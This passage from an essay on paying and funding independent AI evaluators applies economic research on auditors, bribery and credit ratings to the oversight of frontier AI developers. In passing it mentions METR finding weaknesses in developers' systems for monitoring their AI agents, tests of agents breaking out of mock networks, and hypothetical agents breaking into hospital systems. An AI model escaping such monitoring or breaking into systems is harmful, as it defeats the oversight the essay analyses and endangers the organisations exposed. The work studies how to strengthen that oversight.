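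"Wage" here means whatever the monitor would lose if the authority caught it lying, so a monitor with a wage of zero can still be paid for its work. Ortner and Chassang compare the better-paid monitors to the police officers in New York's Operation Ampscam, who posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

AI developers are more likely to offer evaluators future contracts or continued access than cash, but a developer that doesn't know how much an evaluator stands to lose can't tell how large a favour would be enough to sway it. However, the scheme requires that monitors be unable to prove to offenders what they earn, which may be hard to ensure because an evaluator could show the developer its contract.

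Random pay can also backfire. Monitors already differ in how much they dislike lying, which makes bribery uncertain. Depending on how those scruples vary, adding uncertainty about pay can help offenders. An authority can't tell which is happening just by counting reports, because a fall in reported offences may mean that fewer people are offending or that more offenders are paying bribes. Ortner and Chassang cite a study of India in which increased representation of women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women while the actual crime rate fell.

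### Paying for violations caught

Counts of offenders caught are even more misleading when the monitor's pay depends on them. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, consider an inspector whose employer sees only how many offenders he catches, while potential offenders have a good idea of how closely he is looking. Suppose people's gains from an offence are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1. If the inspector catches 20% of offenders, 80% of people offend and he catches 16% of the population. If he catches 80% of offenders, only 20% of people offend and he again catches 16% of the population. His employer can't tell these cases apart, so he chooses the lower detection rate, which takes less work. He catches the most people when he detects half of all offences. No reward for catches, however large, will make him detect more than that, so at least half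 the population will go on offending.

A heavier fine can make matters worse, because it leaves inspectors fewer offenders to catch and less reason to look. But an inspector who strongly wants to prevent offences monitors closely without a bonus, and a bonus for catches gives him a reason to monitor less. If some nonprofit AI evaluators are like this, paying them per violation could weaken the oversight they already provide.

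*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) applies a similar argument to AI auditing. Its model has a government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each company must use an auditor, as it would under proposals to license private verifiers. The players move in this order.

1. The government chooses how to pay auditors, without being able to tell good ones from bad ones.
2. Each auditor decides whether to invest in better methods. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time (p_h = 0.6), while a careless one never does (p_l = 0). Before any government payment, the careful auditor's net profit is −1 (r_h) and the careless auditor's is 0 (r_l).
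3. The companies see what their auditor chose and decide whether to develop their systems safely. They race in pairs to reach the market first.
4. An unsafe company that its auditor catches must slow down, in the main version to half the speed of a safe company.

In the main example, cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. With the prize set at 100, two safe companies can expect 49 each and two unsafe ones 30 each. Yet a company that stays safe while its rival cuts corners loses the race and ends up with −1, so under careless auditing both cut corners. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the range of cases in which competition leads to unsafe development that society would rather avoid. With a careful auditor, a company facing an unsafe rival can expect 39 if it is safe and about 25 if it isn't, so it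 does better by staying safe.

The paper compares two ways for the government to pay auditors. Under "adversarial incentives", an auditor receives an amount g when it catches an unsafe company. An earlier version of the paper, *Both eyes open* (2023), called these "bounty incentives". Under "vigilant incentives", the auditor receives g upfront, and the government takes it back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. With g at 1.2, auditors' profits are as follows.

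| How companies behave | Pay per violation: careful auditor | Pay per violation: careless auditor | Pay reclaimed after a miss: careful auditor | Pay reclaimed after a miss: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, since in the dilemma zone being safe is a company's best choice only when someone competent is monitoring it. If an auditor paid per violation invests in better methods, its clients behave safely to avoid being caught, so it finds no violations and can't recover the cost. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be no violations to collect it on. Bova and colleagues simulated auditors and companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. Under payment per violation, auditors in the long run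 stopped investing and companies in the dilemma zone remained unsafe.

When the government reclaims the money after a miss, the careful auditor keeps g because its clients behave. The careless auditor's clients don't, and it keeps g only in the unlikely event that it catches them. Careful auditing is therefore the better choice when

r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l², or g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

The detection rate is squared, presumably because companies compete in pairs and the auditor has to catch both. With the values above, the threshold is 1, and a g of 1.2 exceeds it. If careless auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, the threshold would be about 1.33.

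Many auditors in the simulation then became careful, but not all. As the top row of the table shows, an auditor whose clients would be safe anyway earns more by being careless, so auditors become less careful until some companies take advantage. Auditing also collapsed when the government paid as little as 20% of the money per violation. Vigilant incentives reduced risk by less when there were ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier of the industry, instead of 50.

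### Visible quality and hidden misses

The advantage of reclaiming payments depends on whether developers can tell how good an audit will be. They can partly tell, because they decide what auditors may examine and for how long. OpenAI, for example, knew that SecureBio would have only four days with its model. Developers may know much less about the tests. In Google DeepMind's double-blind test, for example, Google could not read the questions.

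If developers can't see audit quality at all, an auditor that improves its methods doesn't change how its own clients behave. Suppose a company is unsafe with probability u. If the auditor is paid g per violation found, it expects to earn g·u·p_h if careful and g·u·p_l if careless. If it instead forfeits g per violation missed, it expects to lose g·u·(1 − p_h) if careful and g·u·(1 − p_l) if careless. Careful work is worth an extra g·u·(p_h − p_l) under both schemes, so they give the same incentive. This incentive weakens as companies become safer. Even with g at 10, careful auditing pays for itself only while at least one company in six is unsafe.

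Bova and colleagues also assume that the government finds out whenever an auditor misses an unsafe company. They say that it would have to track AI incidents and monitor companies independently. But unsafe development often causes no visible incident, and the developer has little reason to mention it. If the government learns of only a fraction d of the misses, the threshold becomes

g > (r_l − r_h)/(d·(1 − p_l²))

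If it learns of one miss in ten, g must exceed 10 instead of 1. An auditor that could save $4.5 million by doing a cursory job would need to have more than $45 million at risk on every audit. Small evaluators could not repay that much, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may not want to join a scheme in which one miss could ruin them. For a catastrophic risk, people might discover the miss only when the catastrophe happens.

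Planted faults would help with this, because the buyer knows about every one that an auditor misses and doesn't have to wait for an accident. A government could therefore pay auditors in advance and reclaim the money when they miss a planted fault. If half of all audits contained one, the sum at risk would fall to about $9 million.

Developers can also undo the incentive by paying auditors themselves. Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably, which widens the gap between r_l and r_h that the government has to close. They warn that these payments could outweigh anything the government offers if being first to market is valuable enough.

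### Private auditors or a government inspector

A government could instead inspect AI companies itself. Bova and colleagues find that if it detected violations as well as a careful auditor, it would reduce risk more than private auditors do and make every company in the dilemma zone safe, because it would never become careless. They still favour private auditors, because a government inspector would keep slowing companies down where the risk is low or the gain in speed is large, even if society would rather let them take the risk. In such cases, private auditors who can't deter unsafe companies lose their payments and mostly stop investing. Bova and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, since a government rarely knows in advance how dangerous a new technology is. In their simulations, overregulation caused far larger losses under direct regulation than under private auditing.

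For shared risks, the comparison is less favourable to private auditors than it looks, because the basic model measures social welfare by adding up the AI companies' payoffs and leaves out outsiders such as banks and hospitals. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders, equal to perhaps 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, overregulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments to auditors become worthwhile. By the same reasoning, an overzealous inspector would do less damage. The government might be worse than private firms at hiring people who can test frontier models, but reclaiming payments from auditors also requires a government that understands those models well enough to notice what the auditors miss. Bova and colleagues see the two approaches as complements.

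### Bounties and private enforcement

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, took payment by results much further. As Landes and Posner (1974) describe the proposal in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private individuals and firms would investigate offences and prosecute offenders. An enforcer would keep the whole fine if the prosecution succeeded and pay the defendant's legal expenses if it failed. A salaried inspector gains little from a conviction, so may accept a bribe well below the fine. An enforcer who is about to collect the whole fine has no reason to accept less, so the offender wouldn't save anything by offering a bribe.

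The proposal also avoids second-order free-riding. As Landes and Posner point out, offenders pay the enforcer, so nobody has to persuade thousands of beneficiaries to pay for their own protection. An outsider with no stake in the harm could make a living from enforcement. England relied on similar arrangements for centuries, dividing fines between the Crown and whoever brought the case, and gradually abandoned them in the nineteenth century.

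Landes and Posner mainly object that private enforcers would enforce too much. If a violation causes $10 million of harm and the authorities catch one in ten, a $100 million fine makes the expected penalty equal to the harm while keeping enforcement costs low. Private enforcers who could collect the $100 million would spend more to catch many more than one in ten. The state could pay them less than the fine, but an offender and an enforcer could then both gain by settling privately for an amount between that payment and the fine.

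Competing enforcers do too much in Landes and Posner's model, while auditors paid per violation do too little in the AI model, because the two differ in how much each enforcer affects the number of offences. Each competing enforcer is too small to affect it, so they all ignore the income they lose through deterrence. A monopoly enforcer takes that loss into account and does less. Auditors in the AI model likewise have fewer violations to be paid for as soon as they improve. Bounties are therefore likely to produce too much enforcement when many hunters pursue the same developers, and too little when each developer has one auditor whose quality it can see.

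Too much enforcement is probably a smaller worry than too little for catastrophic AI risks. No developer could pay a fine equal to the harm, so the prize would be less than the value of prevention.

The quality of enforcement is more of a concern. A bounty gives the hunter a stake in the verdict, and Landes and Posner list the ways to profit from it: inventing an offence, prosecuting an innocent party, tempting somebody into an offence, or letting an attempted crime go ahead because the completed one carries a larger fine. A hunter who saw AI agents preparing to break into a hospital's systems might earn more by waiting until they had broken in. Offenders who hear that an enforcer is closing in can also abuse the system by arranging for a friendly enforcer to get there first and share the fine.

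Landes and Posner doubt that private enforcers would frame people more often than public ones do, because false cases are expensive to win. Their argument is less reassuring for AI, where experts can disagree about whether an agent's misbehaviour in an artificial test reveals a real danger. Bova and colleagues fear that auditors paid per violation would exaggerate, especially when real violations are scarce.

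Public bodies can face similar temptations. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* that public enforcers with a financial incentive bring more cases and favor money over court orders that would stop the conduct. With a dangerous AI system, stopping a release or forcing a repair will often be more useful than a fine.

Bug bounties, which technology companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws in their products, have a better record. Bova and colleagues cite evidence that they consistently find flaws for about the cost of a few additional software engineers. The company offers the reward itself and usually only has to repair the flaw, so it has little reason to hide flaws from the people looking for them. This could change if a regulator began to punish companies for the flaws that bounty hunters found. Bug bounties are also a poor substitute for an audit,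 because they pay nothing to a researcher who searches a system thoroughly and finds no flaws.

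## Who pays the auditor, and what payment does to the findings

Most companies that need an audit choose the auditor and pay its fee. Contract theory suggests that they are the wrong buyers, because a company wants a favourable report and can reward the auditor for one with more work. There was little practical evidence on what would happen if somebody else chose and paid the auditor until four economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test this arrangement on several hundred factories.

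### The Gujarat experiment

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, many of those likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and the Board. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

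In practice, the plants hired the auditors and hardly anyone checked the work, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000. At those prices, they can't have been taking all the measurements. The Board thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

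The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
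- Staff from engineering colleges made an unannounced second measurement, or *backcheck*, of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

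Late in the second year, the researchers also backchecked some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. They seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. They even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing an ordinary reading is cheaper than documenting an unusually low one.

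Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the backchecks found 14%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. This suggests that choosing an AI evaluator for its good character would not make up for poor terms of employment.

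Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and most came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate relies on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. It falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

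The Board's own enforcement habits explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but over 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a second experiment in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, in which doubling government inspections from two a year to four led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. That analysis was preliminary, and they suspect that the inspections had a weak effect because any penalty was still several steps away.

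### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would do anything alone. Higher pay without backchecks would let auditors keep the extra money or pass it to the plant. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it brings in clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements.

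There is some evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and backchecks. At plants under the new rules, reported pollution drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began. It did not jump at the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Backchecks probably mattered too, since auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after one of their clients received a surprise backcheck.

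The bonus looks too small to have worked alone. The researchers estimate that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the highest rate paid only 17,500 more than the lowest. On these averages, an auditor who cared only about the fee would have done better to invent the readings and accept the lowest rate. Many auditors presumably feared losing something else, such as their certificate or their place in the oversubscribed scheme. A modest accuracy bonus might likewise be enough for AI evaluators if careless ones could also be struck off.

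The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

Some of this would be easier to apply to AI than the rest. A second team can rerun a test of whether an agent breaks out of a mock network, if the developer keeps the same model version available. Backchecking a judgement about whether a company's engineers take alarms seriously is much harder, because two careful teams could honestly disagree. If pay depended on agreement, each team would have a reason to guess what the other would say. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had around 40 audit firms, all taking the same kinds of measurement, whereas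 few AI evaluators could examine every part of a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors probably would.

### Shopping for credit ratings

Random assignment stops a company from choosing the most lenient auditor. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example of a market without this protection. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and bond issuers usually paid for the ratings that investors relied on. An issuer could get an indication of its rating from several agencies and buy only the rating it liked.

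Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled this market in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In simplified form, it works as follows.

1. An agency examines a bond and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad.
2. The agency tells the issuer what rating it would give. The issuer pays only if it decides to buy the rating, and a rating that it doesn't buy stays unpublished.
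3. Some investors take published ratings at face value, while others allow for the agency's incentives.
4. If a bond with an inflated rating defaults, the agency may be found out and lose future business.

An agency that sees a bad signal can be honest and lose the sale, or inflate the rating and collect the fee. It gains by inflating when

f > p·R

where f is the fee, p is the chance of being found out, and R is the value of the business it would then lose. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and being found out would cost the agency $5 million. If p is 20%, inflating the rating costs $1 million on average, so honesty pays. In a boom, when few bonds default, p might fall to 5%. Inflating then costs only $250,000 on average, and the agency does better by lying. Trusting investors make this worse, because a good rating raises the price they will pay for the bond and so raises the fee an issuer will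 pay for the rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro concluded that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms and when more investors are trusting.

They also found that competition between agencies can make the market less efficient, because it makes it easier for issuers to shop for ratings. This can happen even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakes a bad bond for a good one 10% of the time, independently of the others. An issuer with a bad bond has a 10% chance of getting a good rating if it asks one agency, a 19% chance of getting at least one if it asks two, and a 41% chance if it asks five. Investors who see only the rating the issuer bought don't know how many others it turned down.

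Evidence on who pays fits the model. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the size of the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia, also in 2011, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Any other differences between the agencies wouldn't obviously grow with the amount of business.

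Having investors pay is an imperfect remedy, because ratings are easy to pass on and investors can free-ride on those who subscribe. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, instead got the rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. An agency paid in advance keeps its fee even if it gives a low rating, but it can still lose the issuer's future business. Issuers can also still shop for ratings if they can pay several agencies and publish only the best result. Reforms of company auditing have also been partial. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed auditors under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed, and companies still hire their own auditors.

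An AI developer could shop for evaluations in the same way. If it commissioned five and published only the most reassuring, readers would learn less than if it had commissioned one and promised in advance to publish it. A rule that evaluators can publish whatever they find would prevent this selection without changing who pays, but the developer could still invite the most lenient evaluator back.

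### Who pays for AI evaluation

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside organisations did the other 166 or so.

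The outside evaluations came from a small number of organisations that appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received funding from the developers they evaluated. Their funding also came from a small set of charitable, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain. A change in one large donor's priorities could therefore affect the oversight of several developers at once. The mapping depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and system cards list only the evaluations that developers chose to cite, so the actual situation could be better or worse.

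When a developer pays a commercial evaluator directly, the arrangement looks much like the old system in Gujarat. The largest example is Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work itself because it is urgent.

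A firm as large as Accenture could easily survive the loss of one client, but that probably doesn't protect its findings much. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was also very large when it overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which was paying it millions of dollars in consulting fees. The people who decide what goes into a report may work for a unit, in Accenture's case Faculty, that depends heavily on the client even if the whole firm doesn't. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a wider interest in customers believing that the models are safe. But its agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and it plans to evaluate other developers. If several of them become clients, the loss of any one will matter less.

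AVERI is a nonprofit that works mainly on how others should carry out audits, so it doesn't need to win audit contracts from developers. That makes it a plausible source of standards, though standards do not create a supply of auditors.

METR is the clearest case of an evaluator that examines developers' systems without charging them. It relies mainly on donations, with a small additional income from advising the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier appeal for funds, METR had been open to donations from such employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding.

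Refusing fees has become easier as donations have grown. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 14 serious audits at $5 million each, the cost assumed in the worked example. METR needs a lot of money partly because it competes for staff with the companies it evaluates. In the earlier appeal, it said their soaring pay had limited its recruitment.

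The companies do give METR free use of their models. Developers normally charge by the *token*, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, but METR receives large numbers of free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR listed this free access among its conflicting incentives. It could pay the ordinary price instead, but it would still depend on developers for any access deeper than an ordinary customer gets.

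### The dispute over METR's donors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and named METR as a suitable one. Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, argued in a post on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. He noted that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had placed Anthropic shares in a charitable foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, Good Ventures is by far the largest source of money for a network of AI safety organisations that includes METR. He reasoned that if Anthropic failed, METR's funders would fail with it, so METR could not risk harming the company. He added that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, which increases the demand for evaluators.

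Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check Bass's claims, cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion, the figure Bass uses. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation could lose up to $77 million, more than METR raised in six months, so it would have a financial interest in the findings.

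It would also have a stake in preventing harm, since a disaster caused by Anthropic's agents could lower the value of its shares far more than a critical report would. A far-sighted shareholder might want a strict evaluator for that reason. But a critical report would cost it money immediately, while the disaster might never happen.

The link from the foundation to METR is harder to establish. METR would feel pressure only if it got a large part of its income from the foundation and expected the foundation to punish an unwelcome finding. METR's list of supporters doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures. Either could still have funded METR, because the list is incomplete and some of METR's money comes through pooled charitable funds with donors of their own. A published list of how much each original donor gave would be much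 better evidence than a list of names.

The replies so far address only part of the charge. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". But Bass's argument concerns the foundation's ability to make grants, which rises with the share price. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. According to Protos, METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it seeks broad and independent funding. This is a good answer to Bass's statement that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", but it doesn't address what METR's donors own.

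METR's published work offers some evidence against the idea that it protects Anthropic. In March 2026 it described several new weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, after a similar three-week test, it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, so it has criticized Anthropic and a competitor in the same way. Bass could reply that warnings also benefit METR, because they increase the demand for evaluators. But then no finding would count against him, since a reassuring report would protect the shares and an alarming one would increase that demand. A fairer test would be a backcheck, in which a team with different funders repeated a sample of METR's work. If the team's results were consistently more or less worrying than METR's, the difference would need explaining.

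Other critics worry more about personal ties than about money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such conflicts are hard to avoid while so few people know how to test frontier models, and different funding would not remove them. This objection may be stronger than Bass's because METR concedes the facts.

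On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people have company hardware and office space, and that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That condition covers the evaluator's own holdings, not those of its donors, which were the subject of the September dispute.

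### Pooled funds

Commercial evaluators depend on the companies they examine, and nonprofit evaluators depend on donors who may change their minds or have interests of their own. Pooled funding might solve both problems. Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long term. Until that exists, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. If the evaluators examined some of the same questions, a systematic difference between Accenture's findings and METR's would be a clue to how payment affects findings.

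In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a pooled AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. The plan is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a general system of safety inspection.

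An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and supply the first money, and charities could contribute more. Assessors would need a proven record of finding faults in AI systems and would have to keep the information they see secure. They would rotate between companies after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

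The fund looks large enough to pay for the audits. If five companies each contributed $30 million a year, it would have $150 million a year. If each audit cost $5 million and a second team repeated one in five from scratch, the average cost would be $6 million per audit. The fund could then pay for 25 audits a year, or five for each company. These repeat audits, or backchecks, are worth including because a flat fee doesn't reward careful work, even when it comes from a pool.

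Getting companies to contribute is harder. Boiler owners had a strong reason to want inspections, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. An AI developer bears a much smaller share of the harm its agents could do, and it could save $30 million by staying out of a voluntary fund while still benefiting from public confidence in the industry. Experiments and models of punishment funds suggest that a fund lasts only if it also penalises those who don't pay. The fund could refuse to assess non-contributors, but this would deter free-riding only if customers, insurers or governments demanded the assessment, and a reckless company might be happy to go without one. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The signatories would be obvious first contributors, and adding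 a funding clause would make the pledge harder to evade.

If contributions are based on capital spending, which measures investment in buildings and equipment, a developer that rents its computing power could pay much less than one that owns data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. A levy on the computing power used in training, rented or owned, would track the risk somewhat better. If companies have to decide which spending counts as general-purpose AI, they will have an incentive to classify it as something else.

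Paying evaluators from a pooled fund weakens each contributor's influence without removing it. A developer that pays its evaluator directly can withdraw the whole fee, while one of five equal contributors can threaten only a fifth of the fund's income, and a binding commitment for several years would delay even that. But all the contributors would save time and avoid embarrassment if the fund approved undemanding tests or favoured assessors who rarely delay a release. Random assignment can stop one company from picking a lenient assessor, but it doesn't help if the industry has made sure that every assessor on the list is lenient.

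For this reason, who allocates the money matters at least as much as who supplies it. Companies could advise on technical questions but not vote on standards or appointments. The banks, hospitals and other organisations exposed to the agents could have seats instead, though they might be too strict. If the fund published how often backchecks confirmed each assessor's results, outsiders could see whether it was rewarding accuracy or leniency.

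The Gujarat experiment is encouraging on this point but doesn't settle it. The researchers raised the pool's money and assigned the auditors themselves. The polluting plants had no contribution to withhold and no say in how the pool operated, so the experiment did not test a fund that depends on the industry it examines. A government could get closer to the tested arrangement by requiring companies to pay into a fund run by a body they do not control, but it would then need its own reasons to keep that body strict.

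## Reputation and dependence on access

A flat fee from a pooled fund gives an auditor no reason to be careful, but the hope of future work might. People pay for an auditor's reports only while they believe them, so an auditor can lose years of business after one exposed failure. Economists call this a repeated game because the auditor faces the same choice many times, and how others react to what it does this year determines what it can earn later.

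For credit ratings, the question was whether the fee for an inflated rating exceeded the chance of exposure times the business then lost. With rare harms, it also matters how long exposure takes. Leniency pays when

g > q·δ^T·V

Here g is the immediate gain from leniency, q is the chance that somebody eventually exposes it, T is the number of years until then, and V is the value of the future business the auditor would lose. The discount factor δ is what a dollar next year is worth today. Suppose an auditor's reputation earns it $5 million a year. If δ is 0.9, that income is worth $50 million (5 divided by 1 − 0.9). If q is 0.3 and exposure comes after one year, reputation deters leniency that would gain the auditor up to $13.5 million. If exposure takes ten years, that limit falls to $5.2 million.

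In the earlier example, a cursory audit saved the auditor $4.5 million, and reputation would just about prevent a single such audit even with a ten-year delay before exposure. But an auditor can do cursory audits every year and lose its reputation only once. Saving $4.5 million a year for ten years is worth about $29 million today, compared with about $17 million for the business it would lose after ten years, so cursory audits would be profitable even if exposure after ten years were certain.

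For rare harms, q is probably much lower than 0.3. The testing programme in the running example lowers the probability of a break-in by one percentage point, so skipping it leads to an extra break-in about one time in a hundred. If only a break-in can expose a careless auditor, q is about 0.01. With a one-year delay, reputation then deters gains of up to $450,000. To deter the auditor from saving $4.5 million, its reputation would have to be worth $500 million. A catastrophe might also put the auditor out of business however careful it had been, which leaves it with even less to lose by being careless.

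False alarms are even harder to expose. If an auditor wrongly calls a model dangerous and the developer shelves it, nobody finds out that the model was safe. The developer will protest, but it would probably do so even if the auditor were right.

### Arthur Andersen and the auditor of FTX

Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the Enron scandal, as Scholl recalls in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The damage to its reputation seems to have helped destroy the firm, but clients also had a legal reason to leave, because US prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in 2002 and a convicted firm could not go on auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm was left. The case is also weak evidence that reputation deters carelessness, since Andersen had one of the most valuable names in accounting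 and still approved Enron's accounts.

The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were punished more lightly. Scholl cites their $745,000 fine as an example of how small the penalties can be. Even if such a fine were certain and immediate, it would outweigh savings of only up to $745,000, about a sixth of what the cursory audit saves. Scholl adds that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. This problem is more acute in AI evaluation. If only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, their customers can't easily go elsewhere after a failure, although everyone in such a small field would hear about it.

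Reputation also helps only if the people who choose the auditor want an accurate one. Scholl expects private verifiers to compete for developers' business on speed and cost while applying the minimum standards the government allows. People who buy a building usually want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But a company that buys AI agents bears only part of the harm they could do, so it may see a lenient verifier as an advantage. In that case a reputation for leniency would bring in business, and a verifier exposed as lenient could even gain customers.

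### Permission to come back

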